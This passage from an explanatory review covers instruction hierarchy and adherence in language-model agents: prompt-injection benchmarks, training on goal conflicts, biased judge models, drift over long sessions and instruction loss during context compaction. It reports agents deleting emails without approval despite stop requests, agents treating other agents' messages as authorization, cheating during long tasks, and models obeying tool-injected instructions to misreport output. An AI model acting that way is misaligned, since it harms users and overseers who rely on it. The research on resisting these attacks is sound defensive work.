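Measures that help a weak model may do little for a strong one. Repeating the higher-ranking instruction after the lower-ranking message, much like the added sentence in *OffTopicEval*, made the original GPT-5-mini more robust but slightly less capable. After training, the additional safeguards the researchers tried helped little, reduced capability more, and in some cases worsened adherence.

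### Instructions that arrive through tools

McCauley and colleagues at the security company HiddenLayer made the broadest comparison of how well current models follow the hierarchy. A security company benefits from evidence that models are vulnerable, but the researchers also reported perfect scores for two Claude models on conflicts with tools.

The benchmark has 2,688 scenarios. In 499 of them, a user's request conflicts with the system prompt, and in 1,824, a tool result contains an instruction that interferes with the user's task. The other 365 contain no conflict. In some scenarios, the model works as an agent in a simulated shop, health support desk or programming environment and has to decide which tools to call. The model passes if it keeps to the higher-ranking instruction, even if it doesn't finish the whole task.

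The researchers ran 32 model configurations five times each, with some models included at several reasoning settings. Overall adherence ranged from 32.9% for Qwen 3 235B to 97.8% for GPT-5.4 with medium reasoning. On average, models followed system instructions over the user's in 84.6% of conflicts and the user's over a tool's in 69.6%. They passed 96.6% and 98.3% of the corresponding scenarios that had no conflict, so lack of ability explains few of the failures.

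The two averages come from different scenarios, so the gap of 15 points isn't a pure measure of how models treat tools. The results for separate kinds of instruction are more informative:

| What the higher-ranking instruction covers | System over user | User over tool |
|---|---|---|
| Format, wording and language | 84.5% | 49.8% |
| Accuracy and completeness | 84.5% | 66.7% |
| Confidential information | 82.0% | 80.3% |
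| Which tools the model may use | 71.0% | 77.7% |
| How it may use a permitted tool | 91.5% | 76.7% |
| Permitted topics and opinions | 93.8% | not tested |
| The user's task itself | not tested | 66.6% |

Models resisted instructions from tools much better when obeying would have done obvious damage. They resisted 94.0% of attempts to make them close other customers' support tickets but only 45.9% of attempts to change the language of the response. General safety training may explain part of this difference, and McCauley and colleagues acknowledge that some of their scenarios could overlap with it. Models also resisted only 45.4% of instructions to misreport what the tool had returned. This is more worrying than an unexpected change of language, which is mostly a nuisance, because a user who gets a false summary of an email may have no reason to check the original.

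System prompts were least effective at controlling tool use. Models obeyed a ban on one named tool 89.5% of the time, but a ban on all tools only 53.2% of the time. Training rewards models for using tools to complete a request, so tool use may be another trained habit that an instruction fails to suppress.

A model can do well on conflicts between system and user but much worse on conflicts between user and tool. Grok 4.20, with reasoning on, put the system above the user in 92.7% of cases but the user above a tool in only 61.2%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93.1% and 100% on the same two measures. Open-weight models did worse than closed ones on both, and the gap was much larger for tool conflicts (55.5% compared with 79.3%).

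Wording also made a large difference. For system prompts, telling the model to ignore attempts to override the instruction raised average adherence from 78.3% to 93.2%. An even firmer version, which also prescribed the exact refusal to give, scored 85.0%. Responses to this version passed only if they included that refusal, so the lower score doesn't necessarily mean that models broke the original instruction more often.

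Warnings in the system prompt about untrusted tool output raised average adherence from 63.4% with no warning to 76.2% with a detailed one, but the benefit depended heavily on the model. With no warning, Grok 4.20 with reasoning scored 31.0% and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite 31.6%. The detailed warning raised Grok to 88.9% but Nova only to 35.2%. Average adherence also varied from 64.0% to 75.4% depending on how the tool's text presented the conflicting instruction. Developers therefore have to test a warning on the model they use and with several kinds of hostile text.

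A model could pass many of these tests by refusing to do anything. To check for this, the researchers examined 10,000 successful responses to conflicts with tools and found that about 96% completed the user's task fully or substantially. The newest models in the study were Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4. Both now have successors, so the averages probably understate what the best models can do now.

### Conflicts between whole tasks

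*Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (Chen, Kariyappa et al., 2026) argues that hierarchy training has left out an important kind of conflict, the kind between two goals. The paper divides a task into goals, which specify what to accomplish, and constraints, which limit how. In "Summarize this paper in exactly 3 bullets", the summary is the goal and the three bullets are a constraint. Two constraints can conflict, as when one requires English and the other French. A constraint can also conflict with a goal, as when a system prompt bans a topic that the user asks about. The researchers found both of these kinds in the training data from OpenAI and NVIDIA, but no conflicts between two goals.

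They cite a 2026 incident in which AI agents took messages from other agents as authorization to override higher-ranking instructions.

To create conflicts between goals, the researchers wrote pairs of text-processing instructions that each apply to the other message. In their example, the system's instruction is to put the user's message inside XML tags, and the user's instruction is to swap capitals and lowercase throughout the system message. The right response is the user's sentence, unchanged, inside the tags. The wrong response is the system's sentence with its letters swapped. If Tₛ and Tᵤ are the two operations, and s and u are the system and user messages, then

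right response = Tₛ(u)

wrong response = Tᵤ(s)

Code can compute both, so the training needs no judge model. The researchers generated 9,544 such pairs and trained two small models, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma4-12B, to prefer the right response. They then tested the models on four benchmarks, including that of McCauley and colleagues, whose tasks look nothing like the training examples. Their measure was

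conflict resistance = performance with a conflict / performance without one

A model that completes 80% of tasks normally and 60% under conflict has a resistance of 75%. The training raised average resistance by 34.3 points for Qwen and 19.4 for Gemma. In one test, the original Qwen model tried to run an installation command it found in a project's documentation, while the trained version summarized the project and asked the user before running the installer.

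Chen and colleagues explain the improvement by comparing the higher-ranking instruction to a function and the lower-ranking message to its data. A model that learns this treats instructions inside the message as text to process instead of carrying them out. This is the right way to handle the web page that asks for an emoji, and it avoids the problem with tools in OpenAI's formula. A constraint such as "never mention competitors" doesn't teach the distinction as directly, because it doesn't specify what to do with the text in the lower-ranking message.

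Adding the new examples to existing training data also raised average resistance, by 18.0 points for Qwen and 10.5 for Gemma compared with the existing data alone. But the combined set had 15,850 examples and the existing one 6,306, so some of the gain could come from more training. A fairer comparison would replace some of the old examples with new ones and keep the total the same.

Average performance without conflicts rose or fell by less than two points. In a few categories, the trained models did better with a conflict than without one. Chen and colleagues call this over-defense and take it as a sign that training also needs some examples without conflicts. They didn't test attacks designed against the trained models, so the results don't show how well the models would resist a determined attacker.

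### Judge models that side with the user

All of this work depends on graders that apply the hierarchy correctly, and many judge models don't. Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *IF-RewardBench*, tested how well judge models rank responses by adherence, using human annotations as the standard. One part of the benchmark uses 50 prompts with system messages, many of which conflict with what the user asks for. The researchers had 16 judge models rank the responses and compared the rankings with the human ones. Leaving ties aside, the measure is

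τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

A perfect judge scores 1 and random guessing scores 0. Fourteen of the 16 judges scored below zero, so they usually preferred the worse response. The lowest, GLM-4.6, scored −0.57, which means it put about 22% of pairs in the right order. The other two, GPT-5-mini (0.21) and Gemini 3 Flash (0.16), did slightly better than chance.

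At least some of the judges identified the conflict in their explanations. In one example, the system message required three bullet points and four sections, while the user asked for a blog post with five bullet points and two sections. Gemini 3 Flash listed the contradictions correctly and chose the response that followed the user, because it seemed more useful and closer to what the user expected. In another example, about a vacation in Algiers, the same judge chose the response that followed the system message, on the grounds that system prompts usually have the highest priority.

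The judges' instructions are part of the problem. They were told to choose the assistant that "follows the user's instructions better", with no mention of an order of priority. A judge that took this literally would favor the response that obeyed the user. Wen and colleagues don't report a version of the prompt that states the hierarchy, so it isn't clear how much of the problem better wording would solve.

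Giving judges a checklist seems to help, evidently because they are better at checking instructions than at working out which ones apply. In a separate test, judges received a list of the instructions that a response had to satisfy, with the conflicts already settled, and were asked about each one. Across all prompts with system messages, GLM-4.6 scored 0.41 with the checklist, compared with 0.19 when it was asked only to choose the better response. For single questions without a system message, the checklist made less difference (0.43 compared with 0.36).

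These errors matter most when developers use judges to train other models. All seven judges in the test that were built specifically as reward models scored below zero on the conflicts. Reinforcement learning with such a reward model would make a model more likely to obey the user over the system prompt. Guo and colleagues and Chen and colleagues avoid this by using tasks that code can grade, which rules out most real conversations.

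Judge errors can also reverse a comparison between models. Suppose one model follows the system prompt in 95% of conflicts and another in 60%, and a judge gives the wrong verdict 78% of the time. The judge would report about 25% for the first model and 44% for the second, so a company relying on it would choose the worse model. A developer can reduce this risk by deciding which instruction should win each conflict before grading, writing down what a correct response must contain, and having people check a sample of the verdicts. McCauley and colleagues gave their judge a detailed rubric for each kind of test, and its verdicts matched human labels on all 300 responses they checked.

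## Adherence over long conversations and tasks

A model can become less reliable at following an instruction during a session, even when the instruction's text stays the same and nothing contradicts it. As the session gets longer, the model's attention is spread over more text besides the instruction. If the model has already failed to follow the instruction a few times, those failures remain in the context, and the model may copy them. When the session no longer fits in the context window, the software usually replaces it with a summary, which may leave out the instruction.

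### A marker comment in every function

*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) reports on 1,650 sessions of Claude Code on two web projects, mostly with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The configuration file, CLAUDE.md, told the agent to begin every function it wrote or changed with the comment "// @tracked". The agent then did one of five tasks, from adding a single function to building a page with about 15. A program checked all 16,050 functions for the comment. In sessions without a configuration file, none of 1,669 functions had it, so every comment in the other sessions was a response to the instruction.

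The study tested four things developers often worry about when writing these files. The contradicting file contained an instruction for the agent to keep ordinary comments out of function bodies.

| What varied | Versions | Functions with the comment |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the file | 25, 100, 250, 500 lines | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7%, 64.0% |
| Position of the instruction | five places, top to bottom | 67.7%, 63.2%, 64.0%, 64.0%, 61.8% |
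| Number of files | one, two, four | 67.7%, 68.2%, 61.7% |
| Contradicting file | absent, present | 63.7%, 64.1% |

None of these differences was statistically significant, and neither were the three combinations that McMillan tested.

The evidence for "no effect" is stronger for length and contradiction. McMillan calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The data were about 10 times as likely if length made no difference as if it did, and about 19 times as likely for the contradicting file. Position and number of files have no such support, and for them the study could rule out only differences of more than about six percentage points. It didn't test files of several thousand lines, which some large projects have.

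The contradiction result is surprising, given how much conflicts affected models in other experiments. The file described the marker as a requirement of an audit system, so the agent may have treated it as an exception to a general style preference.

The task affected how often the agent added the comment far more than the file did. The agent added it to 83% to 84% of functions in the two smallest tasks and 71% on the analytics page, but only 45% when it reorganized an existing sidebar. The sidebar task was the only one that mainly changed existing code. None of that code had the comment, so the agent may have been imitating it. McMillan warns that the tasks differed in other ways too.

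### Looking up a fact and following a standing instruction

The usual argument for putting important instructions at the top or bottom of a prompt comes from research on retrieval. In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Nelson Liu and colleagues gave models a question and a set of documents, one of which contained the answer. Accuracy was highest when that document was near the beginning or end and lowest when it was in the middle. McMillan looked for the same U-shaped pattern in the position results and found no sign of it.

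One reason may be that a question helps the model find its answer. If a user asks when a bridge opened, the words "bridge" and "opened" direct the model's attention to the passage that contains the date. But a request to build an analytics page contains nothing that points to the instruction about marker comments, so the model has to apply it without a cue each time it writes a function.

Length may matter too. The position test used a 250-line file, and once an agent has read a lot of code, the top and bottom of such a file are both close to the beginning of the context. McMillan's result is therefore weak evidence about an instruction in the middle of a very long document. The test could also have missed a shallow U-shape.

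### The decline within a session

The largest effect that McMillan measured appeared within sessions. Each further function went with 5.6% lower odds of adherence:

odds after n more functions = starting odds × 0.944ⁿ

Suppose an agent starts out including the comment 95% of the time, or at odds of 19 to 1. Fifteen functions later, the odds are about 8 to 1, or 89%. The share of functions without the comment has more than doubled, from 5% to 11%. An agent that started at 67%, closer to the rates in the experiment, would fall to 46%.

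Actual adherence changed much less regularly than the formula predicts. It showed no overall trend in the task to add a login system. The odds of adherence fell by 4.5% per function in the sidebar task and by 17% in the analytics page task. In the analytics task, adherence in component files (reusable parts of a page) was 98% for the first three functions, 66% for the next twelve and 14% after that. It stayed high in the files for whole pages and layouts.

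The agent omitted the comment at least once in about two thirds of the sessions, and the median first omission was at the fourth function. After that, it still added the comment 55% of the time. Many sessions therefore look more like an early miss followed by inconsistent adherence than a gradual decline.

McMillan noticed this pattern during the analysis and hadn't planned to study it, so confirming it requires a separate experiment. The agent also chose the order in which it wrote the functions. If it tends to write small helper functions last and to leave the comment off helpers wherever they appear, adherence would fall over a session even if the instruction's effect didn't weaken. The decline within component files is some evidence against this explanation but doesn't rule it out.

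Adherence also declined in the second project and with Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.7 added the comment to 82% of functions, but it ran on a newer version of Claude Code with a different reasoning setting, and in a quarter of its sessions it asked a question instead of writing code. Newer models probably do better, judging by Opus 5's results on a similar instruction in the experiment by Tsuchida and colleagues.

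### Earlier mistakes as examples

If an agent omits the comment from its fourth function, its context contains a function without the comment when it writes the fifth. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's earlier mistakes make later ones more likely. They gave models a list that paired common words with numbers. In each turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. The researchers then rewrote the chat history to make a chosen share of the model's earlier answers wrong.

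The more wrong answers the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Very large models, such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect after 100 turns if the history was correct, but errors in it still made them less accurate. Greater size therefore helped models stay accurate over many turns but did not stop them from copying earlier mistakes.

Reasoning did help with copying. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer were as accurate after a history full of errors as after a correct one. Most coding agents now reason too, but this result may not apply to them. Sinha and colleagues read the models' reasoning and found that it didn't refer back to earlier answers. A coding agent often has to refer back to its earlier code, because new functions must work with existing ones.

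McMillan's figure of 55% after the first omission fits this explanation, but it would also fit if some sessions went badly from the start. A direct test would be to add the missing comments halfway through a session and compare the functions written afterward with those in an unedited copy of the same session.

### How attention to the prompt shrinks

In each layer, a model gives every earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. If the model spread them evenly, a prompt of P tokens followed by t further tokens would receive

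share of attention = P / (P + t)

If a model spread its attention evenly across all tokens, a 500-token system prompt would receive half of it after 500 more tokens and 1% after 49,500 more. Trained models don't, so this is only a baseline.

Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, measured how quickly a prompt's influence fades. Xiang gave small models two different prompts, followed each with the same human-written text, and compared the models' internal states as the text went on. Beyond the first layers, the difference shrank roughly in proportion to t^(−0.6), where t is the length of the shared text, so ten times as much text left about a quarter of the difference. Xiang also proved that, under certain conditions, the difference must eventually vanish in models of this kind. For trained models, however, the proof gives no useful limit on the difference at the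 lengths tested, which were about 2,000 tokens at most.

Holding the later text fixed leaves out the way a model's own output can reinforce an instruction. Once a model has started a reply in French, the French words make more French likely, even if the model gives the prompt little attention. In a small test with freely written text, a simple classifier could usually identify the prompt's language from the model's output 512 tokens in, but it could no longer detect a changed detail, a paraphrase or a different genre. An instruction such as "ask before deleting anything" may not apply for hours, and in that time the model writes nothing that reinforces it.

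### "Answer only in French"

Xiang also tested whether extra attention keeps an instruction in force. The method changes the raw attention scores between later tokens and the prompt. For a token at position q, it adds

s × log((q + 1) / P)

where s sets the strength. Adding to the score multiplies the weight, before the model rescales all the weights to add up to 1. With s = 0.5 and a prompt of 20 tokens, the weight at position 2,000 is about ten times what it would have been.

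The system prompt was "answer only in French", and the models were the 0.5-billion and 1.5-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, which are tiny by current standards. This boost raised the share of single 2,048-token replies written entirely in French from 31% to 94% for the smaller model. For the larger one, the share rose from 84% to between 94% and 100%, depending on the boost.

In the conversation test, the larger model wrote a story over eight turns while the user asked for each new chapter in English. Without a boost, the French share of its text fell from 90% in the first turn to between 81% and 87% in later turns, with no steady decline. The model stayed in French from start to finish in 78% of conversations, compared with 91% under the stronger of two boosts that grew with the length of the text. A constant boost of the same average strength reached 88%, so the extra attention seems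 to matter more than whether it grows with the text.

Each condition had only 32 conversations, and the gap between 78% and 91% is four of them. Xiang calls the differences trends.

As a side effect, the boost made the larger model write about the instruction itself more often in the single replies. This happened in the second half of 19% of replies without a boost and 56% to 69% with one. Much of this text was filler, because the test forced the model to keep writing after its story had ended. In the conversations, where replies could end naturally, the later turns contained no more of it than usual.

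Most developers can't change attention scores because they don't have access to the model's internals, but they can repeat the instruction later in the conversation. *Drift No More?* (2025) gives an example in which the small model Llama-3.1-8B began to exceed a word limit in the second turn and returned to it after a reminder in the fourth. In the same example, GPT-4.1 kept to the limit throughout without a reminder.

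### Recent models over many turns

Not all stronger models drift. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) gave seven models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, an instruction in the first turn, then tested them after several turns on other matters. The benchmark separated a group of stable models from one that was clearly unstable, and adherence didn't decline smoothly with length.

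The content of a user's later requests may affect adherence more than the number of turns. In Kruthof's tests on research proposals, adherence to the brief averaged about 3.7 on a scale from 0 to 4 in six-turn conversations where the user mostly just wrote "Continue", compared with 3.8 for a single reply. It fell to about 3.5 when the user instead asked for more novelty and extra components. Human raters found an outright violation in 8% of the single replies and 37% of the proposals written in response to those requests.

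The measured rate depended heavily on the judge. In 8% of the conversations with pressure, Claude Opus 4.6 judged that GPT-5.4 had stretched or broken a requirement it could restate correctly. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the figure was 42%.

Adherence also depends on the kind of instruction. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) found that Mistral Large 3 followed a ban on bullet points 73% of the time at the fifth turn and 33% at the sixteenth, but always included a required incident number. Gemma 4 31B almost always followed the ban. Mistral may have followed the requirement more reliably because each reply with the incident number gave it another example to copy, whereas a reply without bullet points contained no sign of the ban.

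Some results that look like drift may instead reflect a constant chance of error in each turn, which makes failure more likely the longer a session runs, even if adherence never weakens. *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (2026) had six models play out interactive stories based on films for up to 100 turns. GPT-5.2, the strongest, was still free of contradictions after 20 turns in 42% of runs. A model with a constant 4.2% chance of a contradiction in each turn would do equally well (0.958²⁰ ≈ 0.42).

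Training on long contexts can reduce drift. *DIAL* (2026) steers a model by altering its internal state at every token, so its effect doesn't depend on attention to a distant prompt. The paper reports that the effect of a version trained only on single replies still weakened over ten turns, to an overall score of 0.75, while a version trained on long contexts scored between 1.33 and 1.49 throughout.

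### Summaries that lose the instruction

In February 2026, Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, asked an agent built on the open-source program OpenClaw to go through an email inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and told it "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox, but the real one was so large that the software had to summarize the session to free up space, a step called compaction. The agent then began deleting emails in bulk. Yue said the agent had lost the original instruction during compaction (quoted in Willison, 2026).

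That may not be the whole explanation. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* notes that Yue also repeatedly told the agent to stop. Those messages came after the summary, so compaction can't have removed them. The software may not have passed them to the model mid-task, or the model may have received them and carried on.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation 100 times with the open model gpt-oss-120b. Before compaction, the agent deleted nothing without approval. After compaction, the user sent a message such as "continue", and the agent deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions. It did so in 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary had kept the instruction and in 28 of the 75 where it had not.

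Repeating the instruction right after compaction reduced the number from 30 to 13. The number didn't return to zero, perhaps because some summaries had already changed the task. In one summary, a request for suggestions had become a task to delete promotional email and spam.

Wang and colleagues then placed 15 standing instructions in long chats, agent sessions and research tasks, usually of about 100,000 tokens. On average, the summaries kept 17% of the instructions. The researchers built each long chat by joining an average of 128 shorter conversations on similar topics, which may have made an instruction from the first one look irrelevant to the rest. But retention was also low for instructions that occurred naturally in coding sessions, where the best result was 29%. Instructions near the end of a session generally survived better than those at the beginning, with no dip in the middle.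 The researchers attribute this to the request for a summary, which comes last and so is closest to the latest messages.

Most of these summaries came from small or open models. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, tested frontier models on jobs that took hours. In one benchmark, the agent had to rebuild an existing program under three rules: don't copy the original, don't use the internet and write an original implementation. About one of the three was missing from the first summary and about two from the tenth. Each summary builds on the previous one, so once a rule is gone, nothing brings it back. (The models that compacted most often also tended to drop more rules, so part of the increase may reflect which models were still being summarized.)

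Although the models were explicitly asked to include in the summary any constraints that should persist, GPT-5.3-Codex dropped an average of 2.7 of the three rules, GPT-5.4 dropped 1.8 and Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.5. But the missing rules don't explain the cheating the researchers saw, because it began before the first compaction.

Such losses are hard to detect from test scores. Compacting early or late made no measurable difference to how well Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did the work. Salle and colleagues point out that an agent can recover most of what it needs from the files it has written, but that a rule about how to work may exist only in the conversation. In 44 real coding sessions, summaries lost 6% of the users' requests for features, 36% of their instructions on how to work and 37% of their instructions on what to leave alone.

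Whether an instruction survives summarization therefore depends largely on where it is stored. The software that Salle and colleagues used puts the full system prompt back into the context with each new summary. Only instructions in the conversation, such as the three rules in the first user message, depend on the summarizer to preserve them.

Software can protect those instructions as well by keeping them out of the summary. *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (2026) observes that an ordinary summarizer has no way to identify safety rules, so it shortens them like everything else. It proposes labeling the rules beforehand and carrying them over word for word. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message, copy any standing instruction to a separate list and attach the list to the summary. The lists retained 90% to 95% of the instructions. On test questions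 with two possible answers, adherence rose from about 54%, little better than guessing, to between 93% and 96%. A list that only grows would also keep instructions the user has since withdrawn, so the software needs a way to remove them.

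## Testing, rewriting and shortening prompts

Keeping an instruction in the context doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it. Developers can make this more likely by testing, rewriting or shortening the prompt, and they can correct a reply after the model has written it. All of these methods still depend on a model following written instructions. For requirements that must always be met, developers can use ordinary software instead.

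### Testing every change

An evaluation runs a prompt on a fixed set of tasks and scores the results. In an ablation, a developer deletes one part of the prompt, reruns the evaluation and compares the scores. Anthropic used ablation to discover that the word limits in Claude Code's prompt were doing harm. It tests every change to that prompt and requires a designated employee to approve each one.

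In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, Willison (2026) asked whether the team could be completely confident that an edit to the system prompt improved the output. Cat Wu of Anthropic said the team couldn't be, though it does a lot to avoid making performance worse.

Small test sets can miss real effects. In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) gave Claude Code and Codex real tasks from three open-source Python projects. Codex attempted 17 tasks and Claude Code 15 of the same ones, three times with the project's AGENTS.md file and three times without it. A task counted as solved only if the agent's code passed hidden tests. Khatri then simulated how often an experiment with 17 tasks would detect a real effect. It would detect a 30-percentage-point difference in success rate only 57% of the time. An 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference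 would take about 120 to 200 tasks.

Most tasks don't help detect a difference between prompts, because an agent solves them every time or never. Suppose 12 of 17 tasks are like this, and a bad line in the prompt cuts the success rate on the other five from 60% to 30%. The overall score falls by only 9 points, and with three runs per task, the evidence for that fall is about nine successes on those five tasks against four or five.

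Khatri concludes that running each task more often barely helps, but in the simulation, going from three runs to ten raised the chance of detecting a 15-point difference from 13% to 58%. Extra runs still can't reveal worse performance on a kind of task that the set doesn't contain.

The useful tasks also differ between models. Of the 15 tasks that both agents attempted, six were borderline for one agent but always or never solved by the other. A test set that works well for one model may therefore be of little use for its successor.

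If a prompt contains the same instruction twice, line-by-line ablation could lead a developer to conclude that both copies are useless, because deleting either one alone may change nothing. Testing 100 lines that have no effect at the usual 5% significance level will also flag about five as having one. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* recommends starting with a prompt that works, removing one group of instructions, examples or tools at a time, and rerunning the same evaluations after each cut. Cutting in sequence avoids the problem with duplicates because the developer tests the second copy after removing the first.

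### Rewriting a prompt with another model

After measuring how adherence falls as instructions accumulate, Anand and Chattaraj tried to recover some of the loss with what they call an instruction compiler. This is a single request to Claude Sonnet 4.6 to rewrite the list of instructions. The developer reuses the new version for every conversation, so the rewriting costs nothing extra per reply. The request directs Sonnet to:

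1. group the instructions by type, with reasoning first and format last
2. merge instructions that overlap
3. add a note on which instruction takes priority where two conflict
4. present the result as a numbered checklist with headings
5. end with an instruction to verify every item before finishing

Sonnet may not add or remove requirements. The table shows how the rewriting changed the follow rate, averaged over lists of 8 to 20 instructions.

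| Model that received the list | Change in follow rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | +11.0 points | +7.9 to +14.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +3.3 points | +1.2 to +5.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1.2 points | −4.7 to +2.2 |

The gain might have come merely from a longer prompt or a better order. Anand and Chattaraj therefore tested two controls, one that padded the original list with extra tokens and one in which a simple program sorted the instructions by type. These are the follow rates with 20 instructions:

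| Version of the list | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20.4% | 45.3% | 62.7% |
| Rewritten | 32.2% | 50.3% | 56.0% |
| Padded | 21.2% | 48.2% | 48.6% |
| Sorted | 21.4% | 46.3% | 50.1% |

The controls clearly support rewriting the list for GPT-5-mini. The evidence is weaker for Gemini, where padding alone produced 2.9 of the 5.0 points gained. Anand and Chattaraj emphasize that the rewritten list beat both controls on all three models, but on Sonnet the original list did better than the rewritten list and both controls. It isn't clear why sorting the instructions lowered Sonnet's score by about 13 points.

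The gains also fell short of a prediction that Anand and Chattaraj had registered before the experiment. They expected the rewriting to recover at least half of the lost follow rate, with an effect size of at least 0.5, where

effect size d = average improvement / standard deviation of the improvements

The largest effect was 0.43, for GPT-5-mini. That model's follow rate was 76 points lower with 20 instructions than with one, and the rewriting recovered 12 of those points, or about 16%.

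Another test on nine models from three companies suggested that weaker models gain more. Claude Haiku gained 9 points, while Claude Opus lost 2. The correlation between a model's original follow rate and its gain was −0.85, but this is partly because the gain is the new rate minus the original one. A model that did badly on the original list by chance therefore looks both weaker and more improved. Each model also had only one run.

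Anand and Chattaraj didn't compare the compiler with a prompt that a competent person had organized by hand, which might do as well or better. A developer should read the rewritten version before using it, because the rewriting model sets the priority between conflicting instructions. In the medical-scheduling prompt, Sonnet would decide whether a patient's consent matters more than a fast appointment. The compiler also can't delete anything, so it can't fix a list whose instructions can't all be followed together. Anand and Chattaraj suggest a future version that drops the less important instruction and reports the omission.

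### Shortening the prompt

Anthropic has removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its strongest models, such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. Wu told Willison that older models still get the full text, because Claude Code now has a separate prompt for each model.

The old instruction limited code comments to one short line, which produced code that looked out of place in projects where every function begins with a paragraph of explanation. The new instruction is to match the surrounding code, which should prevent this.

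The new wording also has drawbacks. A short program can check whether a comment exceeds one line, but deciding whether comments match a project's style requires a person or a judge model. The instruction also depends on having surrounding code worth imitating. It gives no guidance in an empty project, and in a badly commented one, following it means Claude continues the bad habit.

Wu described a similar edit to an instruction that Claude should always verify changes to a user interface. That was good advice about 90% of the time, but launching the whole app is a waste when the user only wants to change a few words on a button. The team rewrote the instruction so that it applied to larger changes. Wu pointed out that this version isn't right either, because it doesn't define "large".

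Anthropic also moved some instructions out of the prompt, a technique it calls progressive disclosure. The guidance on reviewing and verifying code is now in skills, which Claude opens when a task calls for them. Claude also has to search for the full definitions of some tools before using them. If a 3,000-token guide is relevant to 5% of sessions, keeping only a 50-token description in the prompt and loading the guide when needed uses an average of 200 tokens per session instead of 3,000.

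Progressive disclosure fails when the model doesn't recognize that it needs the guide, because the instructions inside then have no effect. The technique therefore suits detailed advice for particular tasks better than instructions that always apply.

OpenAI has moved in the same direction. Its *Using GPT-5.5* advises developers to start with the smallest prompt that meets the product's requirements, instead of carrying over every instruction from an older model's prompt. It recommends saving words such as ALWAYS and NEVER for requirements without exceptions, such as safety rules and required fields. For matters of judgment, it recommends giving the model criteria for deciding, such as searching again only if a required fact is missing, not just to improve the phrasing.

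OpenAI reports that in a sample of internal coding runs with GPT-5.6, leaner system prompts raised evaluation scores by roughly 10% to 15%, while total tokens fell by 41% to 66% and cost by 33% to 67%. OpenAI describes these ranges as directional and doesn't specify how many tasks it ran or what it removed from the prompts. Other developers therefore have a reason to try shortening their prompts, but they can't use these figures to estimate their own gains.

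OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* reports that GPT-6 Astra follows long instructions better than earlier models but is also more sensitive to stray ones. An unclear line in a skill or AGENTS.md file can make it stop work to ask a question. OpenAI recommends auditing these files, stating that the user's instructions take priority over a skill's, and having the model quote the line that made it pause. The guide also suggests new passages to add to prompts, including one that discourages needless questions and one that bans words such as "delve" and "genuinely".

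### What coding scores leave out

Anthropic's finding of no measurable loss applies to coding evaluations, which mainly test whether the finished code works. Wu acknowledged that the team had optimized for working code first and was still building tests for other behavior. For example, users dislike it when Claude Code suggests that they go to sleep, or finishes two of five parts and asks whether to continue. A prompt could make both habits worse without lowering a coding score.

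Rare accidents are even harder to measure. Suppose removing an instruction meant to protect files raised the rate of wrongful deletions from 1 in 10,000 sessions to 1 in 1,000. An evaluation of 500 sessions would still have about a 61% chance of including no wrongful deletions. There is no evidence that Anthropic's cut had this effect, but a coding score couldn't rule it out.

The same limitation affects the best-known experiment on whether configuration files are worth having. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four combinations of coding agent and model on 300 tasks from popular Python projects and 138 from less familiar projects whose developers had written configuration files. Each agent worked without a file and with a model-generated one. On the second set of tasks, it also worked with the developers' own file.

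| Configuration file | Tasks | Change in success rate | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated by a model | 300 from popular projects | −0.5% | +20% |
| Generated by a model | 138 from less familiar projects | −2% | +23% |
| Written by developers | The same 138 | +2.4% | Up to +19% |

Configuration files made agents more expensive without clearly improving their success. None of the changes in success was statistically significant, so the study doesn't show that the files make agents worse. The developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones.

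The files changed what the agents did but didn't help them solve more tasks. Agents used uv, a tool for managing Python software, an average of 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never when it didn't. They also ran more tests and read more of the project, which explains much of the extra cost. But overviews of a project's layout, which most of the generated files contained, didn't help agents reach the relevant code sooner.

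Khatri found much the same with newer models. Claude Code solved 53% of its tasks without AGENTS.md and 56% with it, while Codex solved 59% without it and 57% with it. Agents did no better when they could open a collection of notes as needed. Khatri examined several near misses and found mistakes in design or logic that more facts about the project would not have prevented.

These studies didn't count benefits that tests don't detect. A team may write an AGENTS.md file to get a license notice in every file or a certain naming style, and code can pass its tests without either. Gloaguen and colleagues accept that the files are useful for unusual conventions, and recommend limiting them to requirements that the project's ordinary documentation doesn't cover.

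One of Khatri's projects suggests another kind of benefit, saving time. Its AGENTS.md file warned that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes. With the file, Claude Code ran the full set an average of 2.4 times per attempt, down from 3.7 without it, and the average attempt took 34 minutes instead of 45. The comparison covers only five tasks and the difference could be due to chance, and Codex showed no such saving. If the effect is real, measuring only whether attempts succeeded would have missed it.

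### Correcting the finished reply

Developers can also let the model write a reply and then repair it. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, from IBM, tests several ways to do this, which it calls Instruction Boosting:

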